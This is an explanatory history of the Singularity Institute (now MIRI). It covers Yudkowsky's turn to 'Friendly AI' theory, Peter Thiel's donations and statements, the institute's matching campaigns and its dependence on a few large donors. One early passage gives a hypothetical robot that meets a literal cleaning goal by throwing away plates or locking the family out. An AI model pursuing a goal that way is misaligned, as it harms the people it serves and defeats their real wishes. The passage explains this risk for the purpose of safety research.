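# Peter Thiel, early technology donors and the research agenda of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI)

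## What was the Singularity Institute, and who paid for it at first?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity, founded in 2000 to build an artificial intelligence that could improve itself. Within a few years it was mainly concerned with how such a machine might go wrong. The "singularity" in its name is the point at which technology produces an intelligence greater than that of humans. In January 2013, shortly after selling its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

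For years, a few technology investors, above all Peter Thiel, supplied most of the Singularity Institute's money. Over the same period, its research moved towards pure mathematics, and people dispute whether the funding explains that shift. The years before Thiel are relevant because they show what the founders wanted when the research budget was roughly one man's living costs.

### The founders and their plan

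Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (soon to be Sabine Atkins) incorporated the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was 20 and had been writing about the singularity since he was 17. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. The three were connected through the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Sabine Atkins recalled in *Introducing another Atkins* (2000) that she had joined the list at the end of 1998, met her husband there and moved to the United States in July 2000.

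Yudkowsky had already posted *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. It covered an AI architecture, a new programming language called Flare, a technological timeline and the institute that would administer the work. The new charity's tax return gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders called this "seed AI", which the Foresight Institute announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* explains as AI designed to understand, modify and so repeatedly improve itself. Each version would be better than the last at designing the next. The end product would be what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

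By September 2000 Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. The institute launched the Flare project in July 2001 and had cancelled it by 2003. According to a Wikipedia article of the time, preserved in a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005), the institute cancelled Flare because it had come to believe that inventing a language to tackle AI had only shown how little anyone understood the theory. The article reads as if a supporter wrote it. But if its account is right, the institute had started to put theory ahead of programming at least two years before Thiel gave it anything.

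### How the aim became a worry

Yudkowsky's early optimism seems to have rested on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. If that were true, the best course would be to build such a mind as fast as possible. He gave up the assumption sometime between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Rice records this realisation under Yudkowsky's own name for it, his "naturalistic awakening".

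To see why that is alarming, suppose someone tells a domestic robot to keep the kitchen free of dirty dishes. The robot could satisfy the instruction by throwing every plate in the bin or locking the family out of the kitchen. A human helper would do neither, knowing without being told that the family wants to eat dinner and own plates. The robot has only the goal it was given. Making it smarter does not supply the missing wishes, but does make it better at finding ways to satisfy the literal instruction, including ways its owners would never have thought to forbid. On this view, a very capable AI is dangerous by default because an incomplete goal is enough to make it so, even if nobody builds malice into it.

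The institute used the term "Friendly AI", capitalized to mark a technical sense, for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work that the institute published in June 2001, Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something designers must engineer, and argued that AI psychology would differ from human psychology in ways that depend on the designers' decisions.

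A program that improves itself by rewriting its own code might lose its good goals in the process, and after enough rounds no human could check the result. This problem leads to what the institute's researchers later named agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. It doesn't involve experiments on existing AI systems. The biography in Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives one example of what the research aims for, a decision theory for agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". In *Transparency and Financials*, MIRI describes the aim as "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs".

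The institute's shift from builder to critic was only partial. The word "Friendly" was in its statement of purpose from the start, and it still wanted to build AI well after it had begun to worry about the risks. Its bulletin for May 2004, Emerson (2004), *The SIAI Voice*, announced a software project to produce the world's first AGI and argued that accelerating AI was the way to accelerate the singularity. But the order of work had changed. By then, the institute's policy was to begin no project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. It described its design for the AI as nearly complete and its theory of Friendliness as far from complete, so it had to finish the theory before it could build the AI it had been founded to make.

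### The first money

The Atkinses were the institute's main supporters at first. It could offer donors a tax deduction only from 8 April 2001, when Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that it had become a recognised public charity. In this period the institute said it was funded solely by individual donors.

The clearest figures for the Atkinses' support come from November 2002, when it ended. Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that he and Sabine could give no more because of long-running personal financial trouble, though both would stay on the board. Yudkowsky then gave the details in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002). The couple had been paying him $24,000 a year as research fellow and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. He estimated that replacing this support would cost about $32,000 a year. An earlier major donor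 had covered four months as a stopgap. He said that after that he would spend his savings and, if those ran low, look for a job that left him some energy for the work, which he would count as failure.

Because Yudkowsky was both a director of the charity and its researcher, the institute had a rule, which the law did not require, that only gifts expressly marked for the fellowship could pay him. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, found the same practice in the institute's Form 990s, the yearly public tax filings of American charities. From 2002 to 2005, Yudkowsky's pay came as grants for AI research, with a note that no public funds had gone into them. Anyone who paid for research at the Singularity Institute in those years was therefore choosing to pay for Yudkowsky in particular. Thiel did not introduce this personal patronage, which had been the model from the beginning.

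### Why not a university or a public grant?

In the same message, Yudkowsky explained why he doubted the large private foundations. He thought their fields of interest were too narrow for a project that fitted no category, their funding cycles were slow, and they were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped instead for a small foundation whose founder could decide quickly and answer to nobody, and thought a single wealthy individual was even more likely. The donor he found three years later fitted this description fairly well.

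In *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), Hal Finney advised Yudkowsky to get a degree, since credentials would make it easier to raise money. Yudkowsky rejected the advice in *The nature of academia* (2002). He pointed to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had earned a doctorate and, in Yudkowsky's view, gained almost nothing by it, because critics kept dismissing his calculations without offering any of their own. Yudkowsky argued that scientists accept experimental evidence whoever produces it, but do not accept a theory merely because it is better than its rivals. He thought the only experiment that could confirm a theory of general intelligence was a working AI, so he would have to finish the project before academic AI researchers took it seriously, and by then he would not need the funding. A doctorate would also take four to eight years, which he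 thought the world might not have.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the list, feared instead that Yudkowsky would work alone for decades on papers that nobody in the field read, while someone inside the mainstream developed the same idea with grants and "lots of helpful smart postdocs". He added that a community of researchers also criticizes ideas and extends them in directions their author had not considered. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: The nature of academia* (2002) that he would care if somebody found a real bug in the theory, but did not need to persuade even a sizeable minority of the field. The outcome he feared was "Someone builds an unFriendly AI first", not losing credit. Sandberg had the stronger case on the question of error, which critics of the institute would raise again.

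Yudkowsky was explaining why he would not apply, and none of his three messages mentions approaching a university or a government science agency, so part of the answer is that he chose not to. But his prospects were also poor. He had no doctorate or academic post, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a period when the gravest dangers to humanity were not yet an established academic discipline. Even Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had Oxford University behind it, began in the mid-2000s with a research agenda mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, and one of its main early projects was a study of cognitive enhancement with European Union money. An Oxford philosopher could get public money for a related topic, but it seems unlikely that a grant panel in 2002 would have paid a self-taught 23-year-old to make a hypothetical machine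 benevolent.

### A director, and a move west

In March 2004 the institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director. He was its second full-time employee. The announcement said his job included "relationship fundraising", which meant slowly building relationships with individual donors. His first bulletin lists every donor for March and April 2004. Their gifts came to about $9,000, of which Edwin Evans gave $7,000. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each.

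The same bulletin announced a search for large donors who would match other people's gifts up to $10,000, with all proceeds going to a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The campaign ran from July to October and, according to the reposted Wikipedia article, raised $35,000. Even so, Reinhart found that the institute ended 2004 with about $32,450 in hand, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had estimated one year of his fellowship would cost. The institute filed its 2002, 2003 and 2004 tax returns on Form 990-EZ, the short version for small charities.

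On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, both in Silicon Valley, where dozens of the institute's donors and supporters already lived. The move brought the institute closer to people who had made money in technology, were used to backing odd ideas early and could donate without a committee's approval. Thiel joined a matching campaign that December. Emerson wrote to Fight Aging!, the blog that published *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, that Thiel did so partly because Yudkowsky's work had impressed him.

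It is harder to say how much the move itself helped the institute's finances. The balance at the start of 2006 was $95,105 on the filed return and $165,284 by Reinhart's calculation, a discrepancy he traced to an apparent filing error. Either figure is at least roughly three times the balance a year earlier, but the campaign with Thiel was already under way by the end of 2005.

### The people

Eight names recur in the institute's history:

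- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder and research fellow, whose ideas set the research agenda.
- Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004, who led the institute when Thiel began to give.
- Michael Vassar, president from 2009 to 2012.
- Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, who oversaw the change of name and the turn from outreach to research.
- Nate Soares, executive director from 2015 to 2023 and president after that.
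- Peter Thiel, co-founder of the payments company PayPal and a venture capitalist.
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to develop Skype.
- Edwin Evans, co-founder of the company Linc Global, whom MIRI lists among the donors of $500,000 or more.

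## What did Peter Thiel give, and what did he expect from it?

Thiel gave the institute about $1.6 million, beginning in the winter of 2005–06. He was then in his late thirties and rich from the sale of PayPal to eBay in 2002. He ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital, and had been the first outside investor in Facebook. The total comes from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The gifts with a known date add up to only about half of that.

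### The gifts, year by year

The evidence for the first two campaigns consists mostly of fundraising notices, which record what donors promised rather than what they paid. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* both relayed the institute's appeal of May 2007. The figure for 2010 is an estimate that staff gave Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, when he interviewed them in February 2011. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* gives the terms of a further match Thiel offered guests at an event in late 2010. The best document is the Thiel Foundation's tax return for 2014, *Form 990-PF* (2015), because American private foundations must list every grant they pay on that form.

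| When | Amount | What the figure is | Source | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Up to $100,000 | Limit of a match that Thiel led | *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Good for the campaign, less so for his own share |
| From May 2007 | $200,000, or $250,000 if other donors gave quickly | Pledge towards a $400,000 match | Fight Aging! | Moderate: a promise, quoted without a name |
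| Roughly February 2010 to February 2011 | $250,000 | Staff estimate of what he gave | Karnofsky | Fairly good, but rounded |
| Late 2010 | At most about $200,000 | Ceiling on the match for event guests | Xconomy | Weak, and may overlap with the row above |
| 2014 | $250,000 | Grant paid by the foundation | Thiel Foundation | High |
| All years | $1,627,000 | Total credited to the foundation | MIRI | High, though what it includes is unclear |

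The sources don't make clear how much Thiel pledged in 2007. Boing Boing described him as backing the $400,000 challenge, and Fight Aging! described him as funding it. But in its appeal, the institute thanked several matching donors and quoted a supporter who had pledged only half the sum, with $50,000 more if the public matched half of the challenge within 45 days. Fight Aging! printed that quotation without a name. Thiel is the most likely source of the quotation, since he is the only matching donor either site mentions.

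In late 2010, Thiel's foundation offered to match guests' donations dollar for dollar until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's reporter guessed that 200 people had come, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money, and only if every guest had given it the full $1,000. Some of whatever it received may also be part of the $250,000 that staff mentioned to Karnofsky a few weeks later.

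Thiel also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference on the future of AI, which he started with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, called Thiel a principal backer of the second Summit but gave no amount.

### Why the figures do not add up

Excluding the match for event guests, the dated gifts total between $800,000 and $850,000, which leaves roughly $800,000 of MIRI's total undated. Thiel gave $250,000 in both 2010 and 2014. Three more years of giving at that rate would account for most of the gap, and no figure is known for five years between 2008 and 2013. The total is therefore plausible, though this doesn't establish when he gave the undated money.

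Thiel could give money personally or through his foundation, which has filed tax returns for every year since 2005, according to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*. He may therefore have been able to give either way from the first campaign onwards. A personal gift would be hard to trace, because American public charities do not have to publish their donors' names. The foundation appears on MIRI's list of contributors, but Thiel does not. Either MIRI has credited his personal gifts to the foundation or it has left them out, in which case he gave more than $1,627,000.

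The Thiel Foundation could also promise a grant in one year and pay it in a later one. At the end of 2014 it had about $2.2 million in grants promised but not yet paid. A charity might count such a grant in the year it was promised, while the foundation's list of payments would show it in the year it was paid.

The $1,627,000 that MIRI lists for the Thiel Foundation could include money that other people gave. MIRI says its totals for recent contributors include "matching funds leveraged", meaning that a donor gets credit for money their gift drew from someone else. It lists the foundation separately, among past contributors, and does not say whether the same rule applies there. Nobody outside MIRI can check, but the effect is probably small because the foundation usually supplied the match itself.

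### The grant of 2014

The latest gift with a known date is the $250,000 that Thiel's foundation paid MIRI in 2014, though it may have given more between 2015 and 2020. MIRI's list of contributors, last updated in April 2026, classes the foundation as "past", which means that it had given less than $500 in the previous five years. The foundation had therefore in effect stopped giving by the spring of 2021.

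By 2014 the organisation had sold the Summit, changed its name and turned from outreach to research. Whatever Thiel thought of those changes, his foundation kept funding it for at least a year after them.

The foundation gave the purpose of the payment only as "Thiel Foundation General Grant". The gift may well have been unrestricted, leaving MIRI free to spend it as it chose, but the label is weak evidence of this because the foundation used it for nearly every grant outside its named programmes, including $350,000 to a production company in New York. The label does show that the foundation did not pay MIRI through Breakout Labs, its programme for young science companies, which would presumably have expected a product.

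MIRI was a mid-sized recipient, ninth on a list of grants totalling almost $8 million. The SENS Foundation, which works against ageing, received $600,000. Leverage Research, a group in Oakland, received $400,000, and the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing cities at sea, received about $217,000. The list also includes $29,167 for Vitalik Buterin, one of the young people Thiel was paying to pursue projects outside college. MIRI now lists $5.4 million in donations from Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which is more than three times its figure for the Thiel Foundation.

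Thiel's foundation spent about $5.2 million on its charitable work in 2010 and $11.2 million in 2014. If the $250,000 given to the institute in 2010 came through the foundation, the institute's share of that spending fell from nearly 5% to just over 2%, although the sum was the same in both years. AI had never been Thiel's largest cause. In 2006, the year the $100,000 match for the Singularity Institute closed, he pledged $3.5 million in matching money to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing.

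### What Thiel said in 2007

Thiel explained his reasons most fully in *Technology Is at the Center*, an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason that took place between sessions of the second Summit in September 2007. He argued that some work would benefit all of humanity, but the benefits would be spread thinly and arrive far in the future, while the people doing it bear the cost today. Companies can't wait 20, 30 or 40 years for a return, and he thought governments and universities neglected such work when it was too unconventional or suited nobody's political agenda. He concluded that these areas were probably short of money and that a private donor could do unusual good there. He called the Singularity Institute "a great example" and put research on longer life in the same class.

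This is a reasonable argument for giving to a neglected field, but it doesn't help a donor choose between projects within the field. To explain his choice, Thiel said only that the institute was a group of really smart people working on an important problem. When Reason asked what he hoped to get out of the research, he talked mostly about living longer and about making sure that the path of technology was positive rather than negative. He didn't name any paper, program or proof that he was waiting for. A donor with a horizon of 40 years has little reason to worry about five years without visible results, and in this interview Thiel gave no criteria for judging whether the institute had failed.

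He was also less sure about the singularity than the people he was paying. He said only that the potential existed, and he thought it might come through enhanced humans, biotechnology or nanotechnology as easily as through computers. If computer chips stopped improving, he said, the AI people hoped for might be delayed by centuries. He declined to give a probability and compared the singularity to communist revolution. Nobody in the early twentieth century could have calculated the odds of that, he argued, but people would have been right to worry about it.

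Thiel sounded least like the institute when he discussed how fast technology should advance. Reason asked him about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel thought this would bring about the future that Joy feared. If virtuous people stopped, worse people would carry on, perhaps in the Chinese military or a terrorist group, and only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He accepted that there were dangers and that some technologies would need more care than others. But he feared that regulation and cultural attitudes would hold back the free countries, where he expected the technology to develop more benignly. He thought the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard".

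He had described the dangers in similar terms when he spoke to Abate, a San Francisco Chronicle reporter, for an article published just before the Summit. Thiel said that an Orwellian state might use AI, or that AI might lead to a world with more accountability and transparency. He added that people now underestimated the technology because its promoters had oversold it for so long.

In both interviews, Thiel saw the danger in who controls the machine. Yudkowsky worried that the machine would be given an incomplete goal, which can happen even when decent people are in charge. If that is the problem, it doesn't help much for virtuous people to build the machine first, unless they have also worked out how to specify what they want. Thiel did not mention this difficulty in either interview.

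This gap is easy to overstate. Yudkowsky also saw a race, since he feared in 2002 that somebody else would build an unfriendly AI first. Anyone who believes that AI is coming regardless can consistently want the careful group to hurry. The institute was open with its donors about its concern with safety. In its May 2007 appeal, it mentioned "the opportunity and the risk", and Boing Boing's notice, from a reader named Tyler (presumably Emerson), described the money as support for research on safe, stable self-improving systems. The matching donor quoted in the appeal called the idea of Friendly AI powerful and relevant. If that donor was Thiel, he had endorsed the central safety idea by name before he gave either interview.

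Thiel's later statement that he thought he was funding something else needs qualifying. He very likely knew that the institute wanted to make AI safe. The interviews suggest that he saw this as part of a larger effort to develop the technology, and that he did not expect safety to become a reason for slowing down.

Two biographies of Thiel mention the Singularity Institute's work on AI but not safety. Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* says the institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", and a speaker's biography at SMU, a university in Texas, describes Thiel as funding its AI research. Because the biographies are brief and Thiel may not have written them, they are mainly evidence of how people introduced him to an audience.

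Thiel's recent remarks are a poor guide to his earlier support for the institute. In a September 2025 lecture, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he named Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person who would be the twenty-first century's Antichrist, a Luddite who wants to stop all science. Thiel was already clearly against stopping science in 2007, when he dismissed Joy, but he was funding Yudkowsky's work at the time.

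### Breakthrough Philanthropy

The event in late 2010 was called Breakthrough Philanthropy. Thiel invited about 200 wealthy acquaintances to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco to hear talks of about five minutes each from eight organisations that he supported. These were the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute, Humanity Plus, the Santa Fe Institute, the Seasteading Institute, the SENS Foundation, Singularity University and the X Prize Foundation. If every guest had given the maximum to all eight, Thiel's foundation would have owed about $1.6 million.

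In his speech, Thiel made one argument for all eight agendas. He distinguished "extensive" technology, which replicates what already works, from "intensive" technology, which takes the best things in the world and makes them dramatically better. He admitted that the agendas might sound "really weird and really strange" to most people, but argued that anything nobody has done before will look weird.

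Yudkowsky had complained in 2002 about foundations whose committees were afraid of looking foolish, whereas Thiel told a room full of rich people not to worry about that. His argument gives a reason not to reject a project for sounding odd, but bad new ideas sound odd too, and he offered his guests no way to tell good ones from bad beyond his own choice of the eight.

The framing also placed the institute among groups that wanted more technology, sooner. An enthusiast would want to speed up nanotechnology, cheaper genome sequencing and the reversal of ageing. Friendly AI fit less well, because the institute believed that success at the wrong moment could kill everyone. A guest who knew only Thiel's introduction might reasonably have thought the institute was another group trying to build something extraordinary.

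### His name and his guests

Thiel joined the institute's advisory board in February 2006, as the first matching campaign was closing. He also took part in its Summits. The 2007 Summit opened with a party at his house in San Francisco, where Reason's correspondent counted perhaps 100 guests from the technology world. Abate reported that more than 700 people were due at the Summit itself. In its appeal *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), the institute named Thiel among the speakers at that year's Summit in New York, which drew more than 900 people.

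The amount of money these introductions brought in is unknown. Donors rarely record who persuaded them, and the institute already had supporters in Silicon Valley before Thiel arrived. But the 2007 notice shows that the institute expected his name to help. In the message to Boing Boing, Tyler identified Thiel as the co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal before explaining what the money was for.

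Staff used Thiel's name as evidence of the institute's quality most clearly in the February 2011 interview with Karnofsky. Karnofsky said he agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views but doubted it had the right team. He observed that impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few of them explicitly endorsed the mission or the institute's ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some impressive people did endorse it, and that the biggest two were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

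Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, whose backing had evidently not settled his doubts. He was more interested in Tallinn. The staff said Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

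## How did the matching campaigns work, and how far did the institute depend on a few donors?

On 21 December 2010, about two months before staff named Tallinn to Karnofsky, he and Edwin Evans promised to match every dollar that anyone else gave the institute by 20 January, up to $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) sets out these terms. Other donors gave the full $125,000, so the campaign brought in $250,000.

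From 2005 onwards the institute raised much of its money through matching campaigns. A few large donors promised a sum, and the institute told everyone else that their gifts would count double until the deadline. Whether a gift really counted double depends on what the large donors would otherwise have done with their money.

### What a $100 gift adds

Suppose a supporter gave $100 early in the Tallinn–Evans campaign, and the institute received $200 with the match. If Tallinn and Evans would otherwise have kept their $100, the match was counterfactual and the supporter's gift added $200 to the institute's funds. If they would have given the institute $125,000 that winter regardless, the gift added only $100, as it would have without a campaign. A supporter who thought there was a 25% chance that the two men would keep unclaimed money should have expected to add $125.

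If other donors are going to reach the match's limit anyway, another $100 gift draws nothing more from the backers. Matching money can also come at the expense of another charity that the backer would have given it to. When Thiel's foundation offered to match gifts to eight organisations in late 2010, it may have planned to give the money to one or another of them anyway. In that case, a guest's $100 might have gained the Singularity Institute $200 and cost the SENS Foundation $100.

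Supporters argued about matching at the time. In the discussion under *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a post on the institute's community blog LessWrong, one reader thought the offer sounded like blackmail, since rich people were threatening to withhold money they could spare. Another replied that a match can suit both sides. Two people might each prefer keeping a dollar to seeing the institute get one, but be willing to give up a dollar to see it get two. Neither would give alone, but a match lets each give on the condition that the other does too.

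The logic is sound, but it applies to donors who are undecided about giving. Evans wasn't obviously one of them, since he had supplied most of the institute's donations in the spring of 2004, when nobody was matching his gifts.

In the summer of 2011, when about 20 donors backed another match, a sceptic asked whether they had all agreed to spend any unclaimed money on a giant party. One backer, who had pledged $1,100, replied with a similar plan. If the campaign reached 80% of its target, the backer would give 80% of the $1,100 and spend the rest on a party. Microsoft would also match whatever the backer gave. This was a counterfactual match, but it covered less than 1% of the $125,000 on offer, and the backer called the plan non-binding. The institute did not tell donors what would happen to unclaimed money when it announced these two campaigns.

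### Do matches work?

The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested matching in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 people who had previously given to a liberal American non-profit. They randomly assigned people to get either an ordinary letter or one offering a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the amount given per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. The two- and three-dollar matches did no better than the one-dollar match.

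So people responded to the existence of a match but hardly at all to its size, which is odd if they were working out what their gift would achieve. If the 19% increase carried over to the Tallinn–Evans campaign, the match would account for about $20,000 of the $125,000 that other donors gave. That is doubtful, because the institute had far fewer donors and many of them gave hundreds or thousands of dollars. The usual objection to matching is about this extra money. If the backers would have paid anyway, a charity raises it by letting people believe something false about their gifts.

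Some of the extra money may also have been given earlier than it otherwise would have been. One supporter in the Tallinn–Evans discussion had made an annual donation a few days too early to be matched, and promised to move the 2011 donation up to January to catch the match. Another resolved to check whether a matching drive was about to start before making any future donation.

The institute had another reason to want small gifts, whether or not the match was counterfactual. Under American tax law, a public charity is expected to get a fair part of its money from the general public. Each donor's gifts over a period of several years count as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support in that period. The public part should preferably reach a third of the total and must not fall below 10%. Suppose a charity receives $400,000 from each of four large donors and $400,000 from small donors,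 for a total of $2 million. Each large donor counts for only $40,000, so the public part is $560,000, or 28%. Another $200,000 in small gifts would raise it to 35%.

In 2011 the institute warned supporters that it was running short of public support in this sense. A $10 gift therefore helped it keep accepting large sums from a few people without endangering its status as a public charity.

### The campaigns in order

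| Campaign | Target from other donors | Backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Led by Thiel | Met |
| From May 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel and others | Uncertain, probably not met |
| Singularity Summit, October 2008 | Ticket sales, matched two to one | Thiel and others | Unknown |
| Winter 2009–10 | $100,000 | Evans and four others | About $88,000 with a few days left |
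| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | Tallinn and Evans | Met |
| July to August 2011 | $125,000 | About 20 donors | Met two days early |
| December 2011 to February 2012 | $100,000 | No match | $143,049, after an extension |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | $115,000 | Not stated | Met |

The first campaign ran for two months, and donors claimed the whole $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Fifteen months later, in 2007, the institute asked for four times as much. Two supporters who recalled the 2007 campaign from memory in 2011 did not remember it as a success, but they disagreed about how much it raised. One thought it had not reached halfway by the deadline, and the other thought it had raised around $270,000. The tax returns are consistent with a shortfall, since Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007 and had apparently pledged at least $200,000,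 though he may have paid more of it the following year. The first supporter guessed that Thiel had used the challenge to judge how much popular support the institute had, and gave less afterwards because of the result, but nothing else supports this.

In 2008 the institute tied a matching campaign to its conference, the Singularity Summit. It charged for the Summit in earnest that year because, as it admitted in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), the earlier ones had won press coverage without raising money. The institute and sponsors had paid the full $110,000 cost of the first Summit, and ticket sales had covered about $50,000 of the second. For the third, backers including Thiel promised two dollars for each dollar of registrations, though Karlan and List's evidence suggests that one dollar would have worked as well. The event's partners also included Cartmell Holdings and Thiel's hedge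 fund, Clarium Capital. Brian Cartmell was another of the institute's largest donors, so the same few people supported it in more than one way.

Thiel did not back the next campaign. Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* names five backers: Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik. The institute published a list of research proposals and invited donors to pay for the ones they liked. Few did, and they specifically funded only two papers. Most donors were content to let the institute decide how to use their money.

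The Tallinn–Evans campaign came next, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) confirms that donors met it in full. Tallinn was new to the institute. He said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he thought this one worth following "across 10 time zones". The gifts that readers reported on LessWrong ranged from £10 to $2,700. The $2,700 was the entire balance of a bank account, though the donor told a worried reader that it was not all of their savings. One person offered $500 if somebody else gave $1,000, and paid when another reader did.

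The institute found many more backers for its summer 2011 match. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists Evans, Cartmell, Rob Zahra and Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, alongside people who worked for the institute or wrote on LessWrong. Thiel was again absent from the list, although the institute quoted him in the appeal. Split equally, the match would have cost each backer about $6,000. Donors reached the limit near midnight on 29 August, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). Some donors gave to fund a particular person, as the institute's first donors had done. Supporters who wanted the institute to hire Luke Muehlhauser, then a visiting fellow, asked people to write "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques. He became executive director that November.

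The 2011 year-end drive had no match. It has a reputation for being slow, partly because the appeal on LessWrong was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. The appeal appeared on 27 December. The institute later gave that date as the drive's opening day, in which case 20% was a good start. Either the drive had quietly begun earlier or the title was meant to hurry donors. One fairly regular donor had not heard of the drive before the appeal.

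The following weeks offer better evidence that donations were slow. The institute had set a deadline of 20 January in MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) and then extended it by a month. In early February it was still about $30,000 short, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) gives a final total of $143,048.84 from 101 donors, an average of about $1,400 each. Roughly half of the total must have arrived in the last two or three weeks.

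Donors gave about $2,600 a day over the 56 days of this drive, which had no match. They gave about $4,200 a day to the matched Tallinn–Evans campaign and $3,200 a day to the matched campaign in the summer of 2011. But the winter 2012–13 campaign also had a match and raised only $2,600 a day, going by the dates and totals in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of matching, because a matched campaign tends to stop at its limit, and someone who would have backed a match can give directly when there isn't one. Still, the institute could raise six figures from its supporters without a match. In the unmatched drive, it mostly lost the money that backers would have added.

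### How much came from a few people

In the spring of 2011, Brandon Reinhart tried to work out how far the institute depended on a few donors. He had no connection with it and had never given it money, though he had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of its rationality camps. He downloaded its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and put the figures in a spreadsheet. He had expected to find a broad base of small donors, but Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the revenue. Reinhart concluded that he "must have been out to lunch" when he made his prediction. He ended up wanting to donate more, so he had no obvious motive to make the institute look fragile.

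His clearest example is 2007, when Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. Reinhart wrote that donations that year consisted largely of these three gifts, so they presumably made up over half. He also found that donations had grown steadily since 2006, and the institute told Karnofsky that its gross receipts from all sources in 2009 were $631,794. If donations in 2007 were no higher than that, the three men gave at least 51% of them. Their share was probably much larger, because the 2009 figure includes Summit income and two more years of growth.

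The institute depended on a small group of donors in 2007. Thiel gave a little under two-fifths of the group's total, and Zahra gave almost exactly the same amount.

The institute took in $756,002 in contributions in 2010, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces figures from the institute's Form 990s. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Thiel had given $250,000 "over the last year". That would be 33% of the 2010 total, but the total covers the calendar year, and some of Thiel's money may have arrived after December. Staff put the institute's income for the same 12 months as Thiel's giving at $500,000 to $700,000, which would make his share 36% to 50%. That range covers the right period but relies on less precise figures, so a third is probably the safer estimate.

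Staff later disputed the value of the whole interview. Louie Helm, who worked on the institute's fundraising, complained that Karnofsky had spoken to Jasen Murray, who ran a student programme and knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged for him to speak to Murray, and that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both sent corrections before publication. Karnofsky's answer is more convincing than Helm's complaint, but the figures are still inexact. Willey had supplied the 2009 receipts and left the other figures unchanged because both sides had agreed to publish them as rough estimates.

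Tallinn and Evans also owed the institute $125,000 for their match that winter. If they had paid all of it before the new year, they and Thiel together would have supplied about half of the institute's 2010 contributions. But donors didn't complete the match until January, so much of the money probably counted towards 2011.

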